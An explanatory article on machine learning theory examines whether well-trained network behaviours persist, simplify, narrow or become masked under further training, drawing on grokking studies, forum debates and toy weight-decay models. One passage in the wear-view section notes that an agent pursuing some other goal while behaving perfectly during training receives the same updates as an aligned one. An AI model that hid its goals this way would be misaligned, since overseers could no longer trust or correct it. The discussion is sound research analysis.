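# Whether heavily trained behaviour can erode into a simpler function

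## What it means for a behaviour to carry weight in the training loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the outputs move closer to a target, such as the right label for a picture or the next word of a text. Networks usually go on training long after they have learned any particular skill, sometimes on the same material and sometimes on new material. The skill may survive unchanged, or it may gradually be replaced by something simpler or narrower that does just as well on the training material but worse elsewhere. One might expect the behaviours that most reduced the training error to be the safest from this kind of erosion. The evidence on whether they are is scattered across work on toy networks that do arithmetic, neuroscience, and language models trained to have a certain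 character.

### A network that stops adding

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the answer is the remainder when the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112 is divided by 113. After training on all 12,769 pairs, a small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) answers every one correctly. It uses a general method that earlier researchers had analysed in detail. The network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and reads the sum off the resulting angle.

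The researchers then continued training such networks on only a small part of the pairs, between 390 and 1,494 of them, without adding wrong answers or a new task. On the smallest subsets, the networks still answered every training pair correctly, but their accuracy on the left-out pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero. With somewhat larger subsets, accuracy on the left-out pairs was intermediate. The researchers call this ungrokking because it reverses grokking, in which some networks switch from memorised answers to a general solution long after they fit their training data.

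Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on parameter size. To give the same training answers with equal confidence, a lookup table needs smaller parameters than the rotation method when there are a few hundred answers, and larger ones when there are thousands. The switch happens at some critical number of examples. The existence of the table is partly an inference. Varma and colleagues can isolate the rotation method's share of the network's outputs, but they do not know how the memorising part works, so they count whatever is left over as memorisation.

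### Loss and the stages of training

Loss is the number that training lowers. For one example it measures how wrong the output was; the global training loss is the average over all the training data. Where the task has a fixed set of possible answers, the usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the $D$ examples:

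$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log p_i$$

On the clock task, a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.7, while one that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.999 has a loss of about 0.001.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and every parameter then moves a small distance downhill. Weight decay acts on the same parameters at the same time: it shrinks all of them a little at every step, whatever they are doing for the network. (The "weight" in that name is an older word for a parameter and has nothing to do with the weight of a behaviour, below.)

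Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example conversations that show the responses the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of learning from example answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, takes the place of the loss, with its sign reversed. Because the training data here are the model's own outputs, a behaviour that the model stops producing no longer receives any direct signal.

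### Weight

The weight of a behaviour is the amount by which the global training loss would rise if the network lost that behaviour. It is a frequency times a stake:

$$w = p\,(b - a)$$

where $p$ is now the share of training examples that rely on the behaviour, $b$ the average loss on those examples without it, and $a$ the average loss with it. Suppose a language model needs some piece of grammar on one token in ten, and the grammar saves 0.05 of loss each time. Its weight is 0.005. A rare fact that matters on one token in ten thousand, and saves 5 each time, has a weight of 0.0005. The dull habit outweighs the striking fact ten to one.

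This way of counting follows *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which treats a network's abilities as a list of separate skills. It writes the expected loss as a sum over those skills, each weighted by the fraction of samples that rely on it. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) similarly defines a skill's usefulness as the fall in loss once the network has it, which is proportional to the number of tokens the network then predicts better. In both papers, networks learn the most useful skills first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) restates this account and adds the condition that a network must train on a minimum number of tokens that use a skill before it can learn that skill.

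These theories cover only how skills are acquired. The quantization model treats a skill as either learned or not learned, so it can't describe a skill that remains while the mechanism behind it changes. Its sum also assumes that each sample relies on a single skill. When two parts of a network can each do the same job, removing either one may barely raise the loss, while removing both raises it a lot, so the weight belongs to the behaviour rather than to any particular mechanism that produces it.

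A behaviour's weight also depends on the current training data. When all 12,769 pairs are in the training set, correct addition on each of them affects the loss. If the set is cut to 400 pairs, the other 12,369 have a frequency of zero, so correct answers on them carry no weight, however much they contributed before.

### Standing pull

A behaviour can have a large weight even when the gradient keeping it in place is small. This gradient, the standing pull, is what still acts to maintain a behaviour once the network has learned it, and under cross-entropy loss it shrinks as the behaviour improves. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score of the correct answer has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is again the probability on that answer. On the clock task this is about 0.99 when the network is guessing and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. By then the pull has fallen roughly a thousandfold, while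 the behaviour's weight is at its highest, since going back to guessing would raise the loss by about 4.7. If $p$ began to fall, the pull would grow again, but only on inputs that are still in training.

Weight decay does not fade as the pull from the loss does. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes two opposing pressures on a network that has already solved its task perfectly: larger parameters lower the loss by making the network's answers more confident, while weight decay makes the parameters smaller. Training settles where the remaining pull from the loss is just enough to offset the shrinking.

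How strongly training reinforces one part of a network also depends on the other parts. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) builds a theory in which the speed at which training improves one sub-circuit depends on how much of the loss the other sub-circuits already account for. A mechanism can therefore get little reinforcement even if it serves a behaviour that carries a lot of weight in the training loss, because another part of the network already covers the same examples.

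Measurements on small networks give some idea of how little parameter updates can change the loss late in training. Uber's *Introducing LCA* (2019) split each change in loss into contributions from single parameters, multiplying the loss's slope for each parameter by the distance that parameter moved. In a small network for handwritten digits, changes to most parameters did little to raise or lower the loss after about 100 steps, when it was near its final value, though the parameters still held everything the network had learned.

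### Behaviour and mechanism

A behaviour is a pattern of outputs over some range of inputs. A mechanism, or circuit, is the internal computation that produces it. Apart from weight decay, training acts on a mechanism only through its outputs on the training data. The forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* gives a counting argument for how much this leaves undetermined. If the output is a single number, each training example can rule out at most one direction of movement for the parameters. With $n$ parameters and $k$ examples, the parameters can still move in at least $n - k$ directions without changing any training output.

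Movement along those directions may have no particular effect, or it may erode the behaviour in one of two easily confused ways. In simplification, a simpler mechanism comes to produce the same outputs on the training data. In narrowing, the outputs on the training data stay correct, but the behaviour holds on fewer inputs outside it.

Grokking makes a network's solution simpler and its behaviour broader. The network starts with memorised answers and ends with the rotation method, which gives the same training answers from smaller parameters and also works on pairs outside the training set.

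*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of narrowing without simplification. Its transformers read a series of worked examples, all generated by one hidden linear rule from a fixed stock, and had to predict the next result. When the stock held between 16 and 128 rules, the networks first came close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule of this kind, and later shifted to a method that considers only the rules in the stock. Error on new rules fell and then rose again, although the data did not change. This is one instance of in-context learning (solving a task from examples in the input) appearing and then fading, a sequence that *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives from plain minimisation of the training objective.

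The specialised solution was more accurate on the training tasks and, over most of that range, more complex. Carroll and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how fast the loss rises when the parameters shift slightly and serves as a rough count of the parameters that matter. The comparison is indirect because they took the estimates from fully trained networks with small and large sets of rules, not from a single network before and after its switch. In ungrokking the two changes happen together, at least if "simpler" means smaller parameters.

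### Five outcomes, two situations

After further training, a behaviour may be kept, simplified or narrowed. It may also stop appearing, through either masking or forgetting. In masking, the mechanism is largely intact and someone can restore the behaviour with little effort. Forgetting means that the behaviour fails on inputs it used to handle. Fast, severe forgetting is called catastrophic forgetting, and it often follows training on new material.

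Whether a network has narrowed or forgotten depends on which data one counts. The clock network has narrowed if one counts only the 400 pairs still in training, but it has forgotten most of the 12,769 pairs it once trained on. Varma and colleagues call ungrokking a special case of catastrophic forgetting.

Researchers study these outcomes in two situations. In the first, the data or the reward changes, as in ungrokking or when a developer fine-tunes a finished language model. The old behaviour's weight in the loss may then have dropped, sometimes to zero, which is enough to explain its decline. In the second, training continues on the same data and the behaviour serves the same purpose as before, so any erosion has to come from what the loss does not determine.

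Prakash and Martin (2026) report erosion of the second sort in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. It got all the training images right within 100,000 steps. Accuracy on test images peaked at around a million steps and then dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Over the same period, the dominant pattern in the first layer changed from a smooth ring to something shaped like a particular digit, which suggests that the network had begun to store individual training images. It had ample room to do so by the counting argument, since it had about 199,000 parameters and only 10,000 output numbers to hold steady (ten for each image).

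Prakash and Martin write in their abstract that test accuracy falls "back to chance", but chance is 10% for digits. On clock addition, which they also tried, average accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, still far above the less than 1% expected from guessing. With weight decay, the digit network lost only a little accuracy. Weight decay is supposed to drive the switch to the lookup table in ungrokking, so this result is a reason to doubt that both cases have the same cause.

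### Telling the outcomes apart

To tell the outcomes apart, an observer needs to measure the training loss, performance on inputs outside the training data, the model's internal structure, and how hard the behaviour is to recover.

| Outcome | Loss on current training data | Inputs outside that data | Mechanism | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Steady | As before | No simpler than before | None |
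| Simplified | Steady or slightly lower | Better, same or worse | Less complex | None, unless the behaviour also narrowed |
| Narrowed | Steady or lower | Worse | May be simpler or more complex | Varies |
| Masked | Can be low | Behaviour absent | Largely intact | Low |
| Forgotten | Can be low | Behaviour absent | Lost or unusable | Close to learning it afresh |

The training loss barely distinguishes one mechanism from another. Occasionally the loss curve does show a change. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks pass through several distinct strategies, which appear as plateaus in the training loss. Splitting the loss also helps. The researchers at Uber computed it separately for each of the ten digits, which shows when a layer learns something about one digit. But a network can replace one adequate mechanism with another while the loss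 hardly changes, and only tests on inputs outside the training data will show that the behaviour has narrowed.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the main tools for studying a network's internal structure. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information off the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may have learned the task by itself. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher records one component's activity while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Circuit analysis tries to work out the whole algorithm. Researchers can apply any of these tools to copies of the network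 saved at intervals to find when its mechanism changed, even if the change doesn't show in the outputs.

Researchers have already used probes to find something close to masking. Networks trained on data with many wrong labels first learn the real pattern and later memorise the errors, and their outputs on new cases get worse. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that the internal layers still keep much of the ability to generalise, and that a probe can read it out.

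Bringing a behaviour back can take very little retraining or editing compared with learning it from scratch. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reports that resetting only the last few layers to their values from before memorisation set in restored generalisation. This shows that the earlier layers were still sound, but because the repair used saved copies of the old layers, it doesn't show how much retraining the network would have needed without them.

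## Three views of what happens to a heavily trained behaviour

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes is normal. Much of the argument is informal and takes place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. It usually concerns goals or circuits in general, not behaviours whose weight anyone has measured. On the stability view, a behaviour stays as it is because any departure raises the loss, and training then corrects it. On the wear view, training preserves only results, and gradually removes whatever isn't needed to produce them. On the masking view, most behaviours that seem lost have only stopped showing, and the old mechanism is still there.

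### The stability view

The forum writer porby defends stability with a comparison from physics. He argues that pre-training moves a language model towards approximate Bayesian inference over its training data, which roughly means giving each possible next token the best probability that the earlier text supports. If some of the model's predictions were clearly worse than its architecture allows, he thinks that would resemble a persistent pocket of high pressure in a gas, "an unstable high energy state with respect to optimization". He can't predict how individual parameters will move, only where training is heading.

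The comparison requires a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, which is a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "the" 70% of the time. If a model's probability for "the" drifts from 70% to 60%, its average loss rises by about 0.022 per occurrence. If it drifts to 80%, the loss rises by about 0.028. Drift in either direction produces a gradient back towards 70%.

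Quintin Pope argues in *Hypothesis* (2022) that training on any one example slightly damages the circuits that the example doesn't use, like a small dose of catastrophic forgetting. A circuit that serves a single example is therefore damaged by training on all the others, while a circuit that serves many examples is repaired often. If that is right, behaviours that training uses often should be the hardest to erode. A behaviour whose weight comes from rare but serious cases would have to survive longer between repairs.

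Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reason for persistence in his reply to Pope. Once every correct answer is nearly certain, the loss has almost no gradient left to change anything, at least without something like weight decay. The mechanism then persists through inertia and lasts only until something else moves its parameters, whereas a mechanism that training repairs would recover.

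The forum user kh similarly claims in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* that "nothing interesting ever happens during a random walk on a loss min surface", meaning that random movement among equally good parameter settings does not build new structure. This is hard to reconcile with Prakash and Martin's digit network, which lost about half its test accuracy while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The network is not a clean counterexample, because a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by assigning higher probability to the correct answers, so its movement may not have been random.

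porby adds an important reservation. The network has degrees of freedom outside the training distribution (the range of inputs that training covers), and the same dynamics do not bind them. Somebody who deliberately built circuitry that acts only out there might find that it survives. For the same reason, his argument offers no protection to useful behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution. When Varma and colleagues cut the clock network's training set to a few hundred pairs, wrong answers on the other pairs created no high-pressure pocket at all. Someone can hold the stability view about outputs on the training data and still expect a good deal of narrowing.

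### The wear view

Thane Ruthenis argues for something close to the wear view in *In defense of wrapper minds*. A wrapper-mind is an agent in which every skill and habit serves one fixed goal. Ruthenis expects training to move agents in that direction, though not to produce a pure wrapper-mind. He argues that any goal other than the rewarded one will sometimes reduce the agent's reward, and that training then weakens that goal in proportion to how distracting it is.

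In the comment thread, Ruthenis tests this with a thought experiment based on CoastRunners, a racing video game in which an AI agent learned to circle in a lagoon and collect points instead of finishing the course. In Ruthenis's version, the game rewards only winning the race, and the agent has picked up a habit of making a donut, a tight circle, before it goes on to win. The donut precedes every win, so the reward reinforces it along with everything else the boat did. But training won't refine the donuts, because better ones earn no extra reward. It will favour shorter ones, which let the boat win sooner. As long as their shape varies a little, Ruthenis argues, "the donuts would get smaller and smaller until it stops doing them altogether".

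For the simplest reinforcement learning methods, a short formula shows what this argument needs. Let the agent draw the length $d$ of each donut at random around an average $\mu$, and let $R$ be the reward for the episode. On average, training moves $\mu$ in proportion to the covariance of the two:

$$\Delta\mu \propto \mathrm{Cov}(d, R)$$

If longer donuts tend to earn lower rewards, the covariance is negative and the donuts shrink. If every donut is identical, or if the boat always wins and any win earns the same reward however late it comes, the covariance is zero and the habit stays. So the habit wears away only if the donuts vary in length and longer ones tend to earn less. Ruthenis himself says that variation is needed, but whether longer donuts earn less depends on how the developer sets up the reward.

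A critic in the thread argues the opposite, that a trained habit persists by default. On this view the donut habit is a circuit in the network's parameters, and "Unless you actively disconnect or overwrite it, it won't go anywhere." The critic expects agents to pick up some influence on their decisions early in training, which then stays and affects everything they learn afterwards. The critic agrees that training would in theory eventually select away a tendency that earns no reward, but replies that real training never converges. Both sides therefore accept that an unrewarded habit would lose out with enough training, and they disagree about whether a training run lasts long enough for that to matter.

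The critic also argues that in reinforcement learning, a settled habit can persist because the agent doesn't try the alternatives that would displace it. An agent's actions determine what it learns from. If a chess program that already plays well starts being rewarded for marching its king unprotected into the enemy pawns, it will still steer away from such positions, so it never receives the reward or learns from it. This kind of stability needs no corrective pressure from the loss, and it can even preserve behaviour that scores badly.

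An agent with memory might also practise its donuts within a single episode, but Ruthenis doubts that such practice could keep pace with racing skill. When the boat gets unusually good at racing during an episode, the reward makes that improvement more likely next time. The reward doesn't reinforce unusual progress at donuts, so only racing also improves between episodes.

The donut is a poor model of a heavily trained behaviour in one respect, because it never earned any reward. The reward in this example depends on racing, and nobody in the thread expects the boat to forget how to race. For a heavily trained behaviour, the wear argument applies only to the surplus, meaning the parts that the current reward does not depend on. After the clock network's training set shrank, its correct answers on the left-out pairs became surplus. Reasoning that a model writes out before an answer may also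 become surplus once the answer no longer depends on it.

Even then, Ruthenis's rule implies that the loss does not push against surplus that doesn't increase it. Something else would have to remove that surplus, such as weight decay or a competing mechanism that performs slightly better on the training data. His critics add that an agent that pursues some other goal but behaves perfectly during training produces the same updates as one that pursues the rewarded goal, because reward depends only on behaviour. Another commenter gives the simpler example of a network with a rule such as "if there is a circle, move right", which may earn full reward although nothing inside the network represents the reward.

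One critic also complains that the argument risks becoming circular, because whenever an agent keeps some unrewarded goal, a defender can reply that the training wasn't varied or strong enough. The wear view is testable only if it specifies how much surplus a given amount of training should wear away.

### Wear that ends in something more general

The boat example suggests that wear makes behaviour smaller. Another view is that training replaces many separate habits with one broader rule. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this value systematization when it happens to goals. The system comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a model trained separately not to insult people, not to reveal their addresses and not to deceive them might come to treat all three as cases of respect for persons. Its answers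 on the training data would be the same, but the broader principle would also guide it in situations that none of the three rules covers. It might also make exceptions that the separate rules never allowed.

One commenter accepted Ngo's idea as a description of training with regularisation (any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions, such as weight decay) but doubted that the process is inevitable. The commenter argued that training moves towards something like the least complex circuitry for the system as a whole, which usually includes some stored shortcuts. A network might therefore systematise only some of its habits.

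Pope proposes a mechanism for this kind of merging. Suppose a network has memorised two answers, each in its own attention head (a component of a transformer that picks out relevant parts of the input). Training reinforces each head only when its own example comes up. A single head that stores both answers is reinforced by both examples, so it should displace the separate pair. Pope supposes that small circuits keep merging into larger ones until the only way to fit more answers into one circuit is to compute the actual rule, and that grokking is the end of this long series of mergers.

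Pope explicitly uses "general" to mean the number of training examples on which a circuit gives the right answer, not how well it handles new inputs. By this measure, the head that stores two answers is more general than either of the heads it replaces, even though it would still fail on anything new. His hypothesis does not predict what happened to the clock network on its reduced training set, because the rotation method and a single large lookup table could both give the right answer for every remaining pair, which makes them equally general. Something else must have decided between them, and Varma and colleagues propose that it was parameter size.

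Pope also points to the timing in one replication of grokking. The loss on held-out data began to fall at around step 13,000, while the lowest training loss stayed flat or rose until about step 23,000. He concludes that the generalisation did not at first come from lowering the training loss. If he is right, a network's mechanism can change in a consistent direction without any immediate gain on the training examples, which the wear view requires. Shah agreed that his own account had not predicted this. However, this was a single run, and the commenters were reading the step numbers off a plot.

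Shah proposed instead that grokking is a special case. In most networks, he thought, small circuits merge gradually, much as Pope describes, producing a smooth loss curve. Abstract arithmetic may have no intermediate solutions between memorising and the true rule. The switch would then be slow only because the gradients have become tiny, and raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) once grokking has begun should speed it up.

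Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and with a tenfold increase the switch took about 150 steps instead of 1,700. Pope's run with a tenfold increase never reached high accuracy on held-out data, though one with a fiftyfold increase reached it sooner than normal. When Lieberum moved to a harder task involving permutations, no increase helped. Shah eventually conceded that the trick does not work in general. The experiments counted against Shah's explanation but gave little support to Pope's, since Pope had argued that faster convergence would not favour either account.

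Two weeks later, in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Hebbar (2022) asked for little-known work on deep networks. Pope recommended his own post but added that he was not certain the hypothesis was correct.

Others expect gradient descent to favour shallow solutions over general ones. In the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one participant says that natural selection produced the human brain's very general learning ability, whereas gradient descent tends to instil shallower solutions. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that this happens because refining a solution that already works reasonably well is easier than overhauling it, even if a completely new solution would be simpler. Training would then accumulate combinations of shallow circuits. On this account, a heavily trained behaviour could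 stay complicated indefinitely, because no single small change towards the simpler version reduces the loss.

### The masking view

"Crystal Guy", a character in the dialogue *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, gives the clearest statement of the masking view. He tells a sceptical researcher that a network forms much as a crystal does, with early structure serving as the template for later growth. He compares reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, to reheating a crystal that has already set: "surface layers remelt but deep structure stays frozen". On this view, the training changes the layers nearest the output, and therefore the behaviour that people see.

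A crystal is only an analogy, but a small calculation gives a reason to expect something similar in a network. Suppose an old mechanism $f$, with parameters $\theta$, reaches the output $y$ through a gate $g$, so that $y = g\,f_\theta(x)$. If new training penalises the old behaviour, it can either dismantle $f$ or close the gate. The gradient on the mechanism's parameters is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\; g\; \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

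As the gate closes, $g$ approaches zero and so does this gradient, so training stops changing the mechanism it has switched off. Weight decay still shrinks the parameters, but slowly. At a rate of one part in 100,000 per step, they keep 99% of their size after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 100,000. Fine-tuning could therefore hide a behaviour quickly but take a very long time to erase it.

The calculation assumes that the mechanism has its own parameters. If new skills need the same parameters, new training will overwrite them whether the gate is open or closed. The crystal analogy allows for this too, since stronger reheating melts the crystal more deeply. Real networks also may not have a single gate. Experiments on what later training erases and what it only hides are a much better test of the view than the analogy.

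### Can one mechanism turn into another by small steps?

Gradient descent may never replace an old mechanism with a simpler one, however much better the simpler one is, if every route between them first raises the loss. A commenter under Pope's post made this objection using an example from metallurgy. A piece of metal would have lower energy as one giant crystal, yet most metals remain made of many small grains, even over geological time. To merge the grains, atoms would first have to pass through higher-energy states, and the rate of grain growth falls exponentially with the height of that barrier. A memorising circuit that still contributes to correct answers presents a similar barrier, because removing it would reduce accuracy.

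Another commenter answered that networks have too many parameters to get stuck in this way. A network is stuck only where no small change to any combination of parameters would help, and such places should be rare. Some small change will almost always weaken the old circuit and strengthen the new one without increasing the loss.

The objector replied with an example from chip design. A chip can multiply two numbers with a long cascade of adders, or it can use the Karatsuba method, which splits each number into halves and needs three smaller multiplications instead of the obvious four. Both designs give the right product, but a circuit halfway between them gives nonsense. Having many parts doesn't remove this problem. A memory chip has millions of connections, and changing any one of them makes it worse, although adding a row and removing a column might improve it.

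The other side's best answer was a mixture. If a network contains both multipliers, its output can be

$$a \cdot \text{cascade}(x,y) + (1-a)\cdot \text{Karatsuba}(x,y)$$

Since both terms equal the true product, the output is correct for every value of $a$, and training can move $a$ from 1 to 0 without raising the loss. The commenter admitted that this was a toy example, that it works only if the two circuits don't share parameters, and that a network was unlikely to develop two multipliers at once. On that last point, the objector argued that going from two circuits to one is pruning, which doesn't explain how the second circuit formed while the first was already computing the product.

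The earlier work on competing sub-circuits showed that a mechanism gets little reinforcement when another already covers the same examples. A second circuit can still appear, as the clock task shows. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* found that the rotation method formed gradually, well before accuracy on held-out pairs jumped, and that the memorised answers faded afterwards. The network therefore contained a mixture of both methods before the memorised answers were pruned. This doesn't show that a network can grow a replacement for every mechanism.

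Weight decay complicates the mixture argument. Suppose the old circuit needs parameters of total squared size $A$ to produce the full output alone, and the new one needs a smaller amount $B$. If each circuit's output passes through $k$ layers that multiply together, the mixture needs

$$S(a) = A\,a^{2/k} + B\,(1-a)^{2/k}$$

With two layers, this total falls in a straight line from $A$ to $B$, so every step towards the new circuit makes the parameters smaller. With three layers, $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$, the total first rises from 1.2 to about 1.4, and starts to fall only once the new circuit supplies more than 37% of the output. The training loss stays constant throughout, but weight decay opposes the shift before that point and favours it afterwards. So both commenters could be right, depending on the depth of the circuits and on how much of the replacement already exists.

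Two studies of grokking suggest different things about barriers. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* used linear networks, which only multiply and add, and set the regularisation to trap them in a state of low accuracy. The networks escaped only when the randomness of training carried them over an energy barrier, and their escape times followed the same exponential law as many chemical reactions. This shows that barriers can cause long delays, but the researchers created the traps deliberately, in networks far simpler than a transformer.

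*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* examined transformers on arithmetic tasks and found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising. Entropy here measures how many parameter settings share a given training loss and test accuracy, so the result means that the network does not have to pass through unusually rare settings. The result comes from a more realistic network, but it concerns how common the intermediate settings are and does not establish that the path goes downhill at every step.

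A commenter on *Crystals in NNs technical companion piece* doubts that barriers are usual, and thinks the network is typically moving downhill all the time but sometimes takes a while. kh focuses on how mechanisms form. If a landscape has two equally deep craters, one isolated and one with a valley leading down into it, far more starting points drain into the one with the valley. Similarly, kh argues, training overwhelmingly finds structures that it can build one useful piece at a time. If so, the simplest possible replacement for a behaviour matters less than the simplest one that training can reach from the network's current state.

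### Where the views part

The three views can overlap. In a single run, a network could keep its training outputs steady, lose some of its surplus, and retain silenced mechanisms. But the views lead to different expectations on four points.

1. **The size of the standing pull.** The stability view needs the gradient on a well-learned behaviour to be large enough to undo the damage from other training, or at least to grow quickly when damage occurs. If that gradient is nearly zero most of the time, the behaviour's survival depends on whether anything else is moving the parameters.

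2. **Whether internal change has a direction.** Random wandering inside the network would be compatible with stability, whereas the wear view predicts a consistent trend, for example towards smaller parameters or fewer active parts.

3. **Whether replacements are simpler or narrower.** Pope and Ngo expect many special cases to give way to fewer, broader ones, and the boat argument implies the loss of whatever the reward doesn't pay for. Tests on new inputs can separate these, provided that someone also measures the complexity of the mechanism, since grokking and ungrokking can both end in a simpler one.

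4. **Whether lost behaviour can be recovered.** If masking is the usual cause, most behaviours that seem lost should come back after a little retraining or a small edit.

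## How strongly the loss holds a behaviour that is already learned

The stability view depends on the loss correcting a behaviour whenever it starts to change. Under cross-entropy loss, the strength of that correction depends mainly on how well the behaviour currently works. The behaviour's weight has very little effect until the behaviour begins to fail.

### How the gradient fades

The slope of $1-p$ from the clock task also applies to each token a language model predicts. The gradient also pushes down the raw scores of all the other tokens, by amounts that add up to another $1-p$, so the total push is $2(1-p)$, as *GAW-PO* (2026) shows. The gradient over a whole response therefore comes mostly from the few tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

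This is the gradient at the output, and the layers in between could in principle change how it depends on $p$. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that for a single token the gradient at any layer lies between two fixed multiples of $1-p$, as long as there are limits on how much each layer can stretch or shrink a signal. They also measured the gradient over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter language model learning logic puzzles by reinforcement learning, and found it was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

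In Yang and colleagues' experiment, what happened to a well-learned token over a single training step depended mostly on training aimed at other tokens. Among tokens that the reward favoured and that already had a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after a step. Updating the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the confident tokens more than updating it on the confident tokens themselves. A token near certainty has little room to rise, and one step can't show whether later steps reverse a drop. But when they reduced the influence of the unlikely tokens, a smaller model's results on the puzzles improved by up to 46%, which suggests that interference from those tokens had been hurting performance.

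### A model with one parameter

A toy model, constructed here purely as an illustration, shows how weight and standing pull are related. Suppose that a network chooses between two answers. Let $\theta$ be its margin, the raw score of the right answer minus the raw score of the wrong one, so that the right answer has probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Treat the margin as the network's only parameter, with the loss

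$$L(\theta) = w\log(1+e^{-\theta}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy loss multiplied by $w$, which sets how much the behaviour counts in training. The second is weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Under gradient descent the margin settles where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{w}{1+e^{\theta}} = \lambda\theta$$

The left side is the steady pull from the loss, and the right side is the shrinking it has to offset. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the values are:

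| $w$ | Margin at balance | Probability of the right answer | Standing pull | Pull if the margin fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 97% | 0.034 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 0.052 | 5 |

A hundredfold rise in $w$ only about triples the margin and the standing pull, because for a given $w$ the pull falls roughly exponentially as the network becomes more confident. The weight in the strict sense, which is the rise in loss if the network went back to choosing between the two options at random, goes from about 0.05 to about 6.9. Once the margin is well above zero, the balance point is roughly $\theta \approx \log(w/\lambda) - \log\theta$, so a tenfold increase in $w$ adds less than 2.3 to the margin. That increase in confidence removes most of the extra pull.

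Without weight decay there is no balance point, and weight makes even less difference to the pull. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that the parameters keep growing forever, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls as one over the number of steps. The toy model behaves in the same way. After $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, its margin is about $\log(\eta w t)$, which makes the pull

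$$w e^{-\theta} \approx \frac{w}{\eta w t} = \frac{1}{\eta t}$$

The $w$ cancels, so after enough training the loss pulls equally hard on a heavy behaviour and a light one. The only difference is that the heavy one has a larger margin.

Soudry and colleagues also showed that the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. If this carries over to larger networks, the remaining gradient for a well-learned behaviour late in training comes almost entirely from its borderline cases rather than its easy ones.

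### When the weight drops to zero

If a developer removes every example that uses the behaviour, $w$ becomes zero and only weight decay acts on the margin. Each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$, so that

$$\theta_t = \theta_0(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx \theta_0 e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

The margin halves every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Developers of language models typically set $\lambda$ to 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, reasonable for fine-tuning, the half-life is about 693,000 steps. At $3\times10^{-4}$, closer to a pre-training rate, it is about 23,000 steps.

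Weight decay alone barely erodes a learned behaviour in a short fine-tune. At the lower rate, 1,000 steps would shrink the margin by 0.1%. A full half-life would reduce a margin of 5.25 to about 2.6, where the right answer still has a probability of 93%. Since the margin approaches zero without crossing it, weight decay can never make the wrong answer more likely than the right one in this model.

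Most large language models are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so the balance points in the table hold only for plain gradient descent. The half-life still applies, because AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that parameters under AdamW are a moving average of past updates, in which old updates fade over a timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The half-life is $\ln 2$ times that timescale.

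The outputs can change faster or slower than the weights. If a margin comes from ten layers that multiply together and all shrink at the same rate, it halves ten times as fast as the weights do, in about 69,000 steps at the fine-tuning rate. The main theorem in Wang and Aitchison's paper concerns scale-invariant networks, whose outputs stay the same when all the parameters shrink by the same factor, so uniform decay would not change their answers. Real transformers normalise many of their internal signals and probably fall between these two cases.

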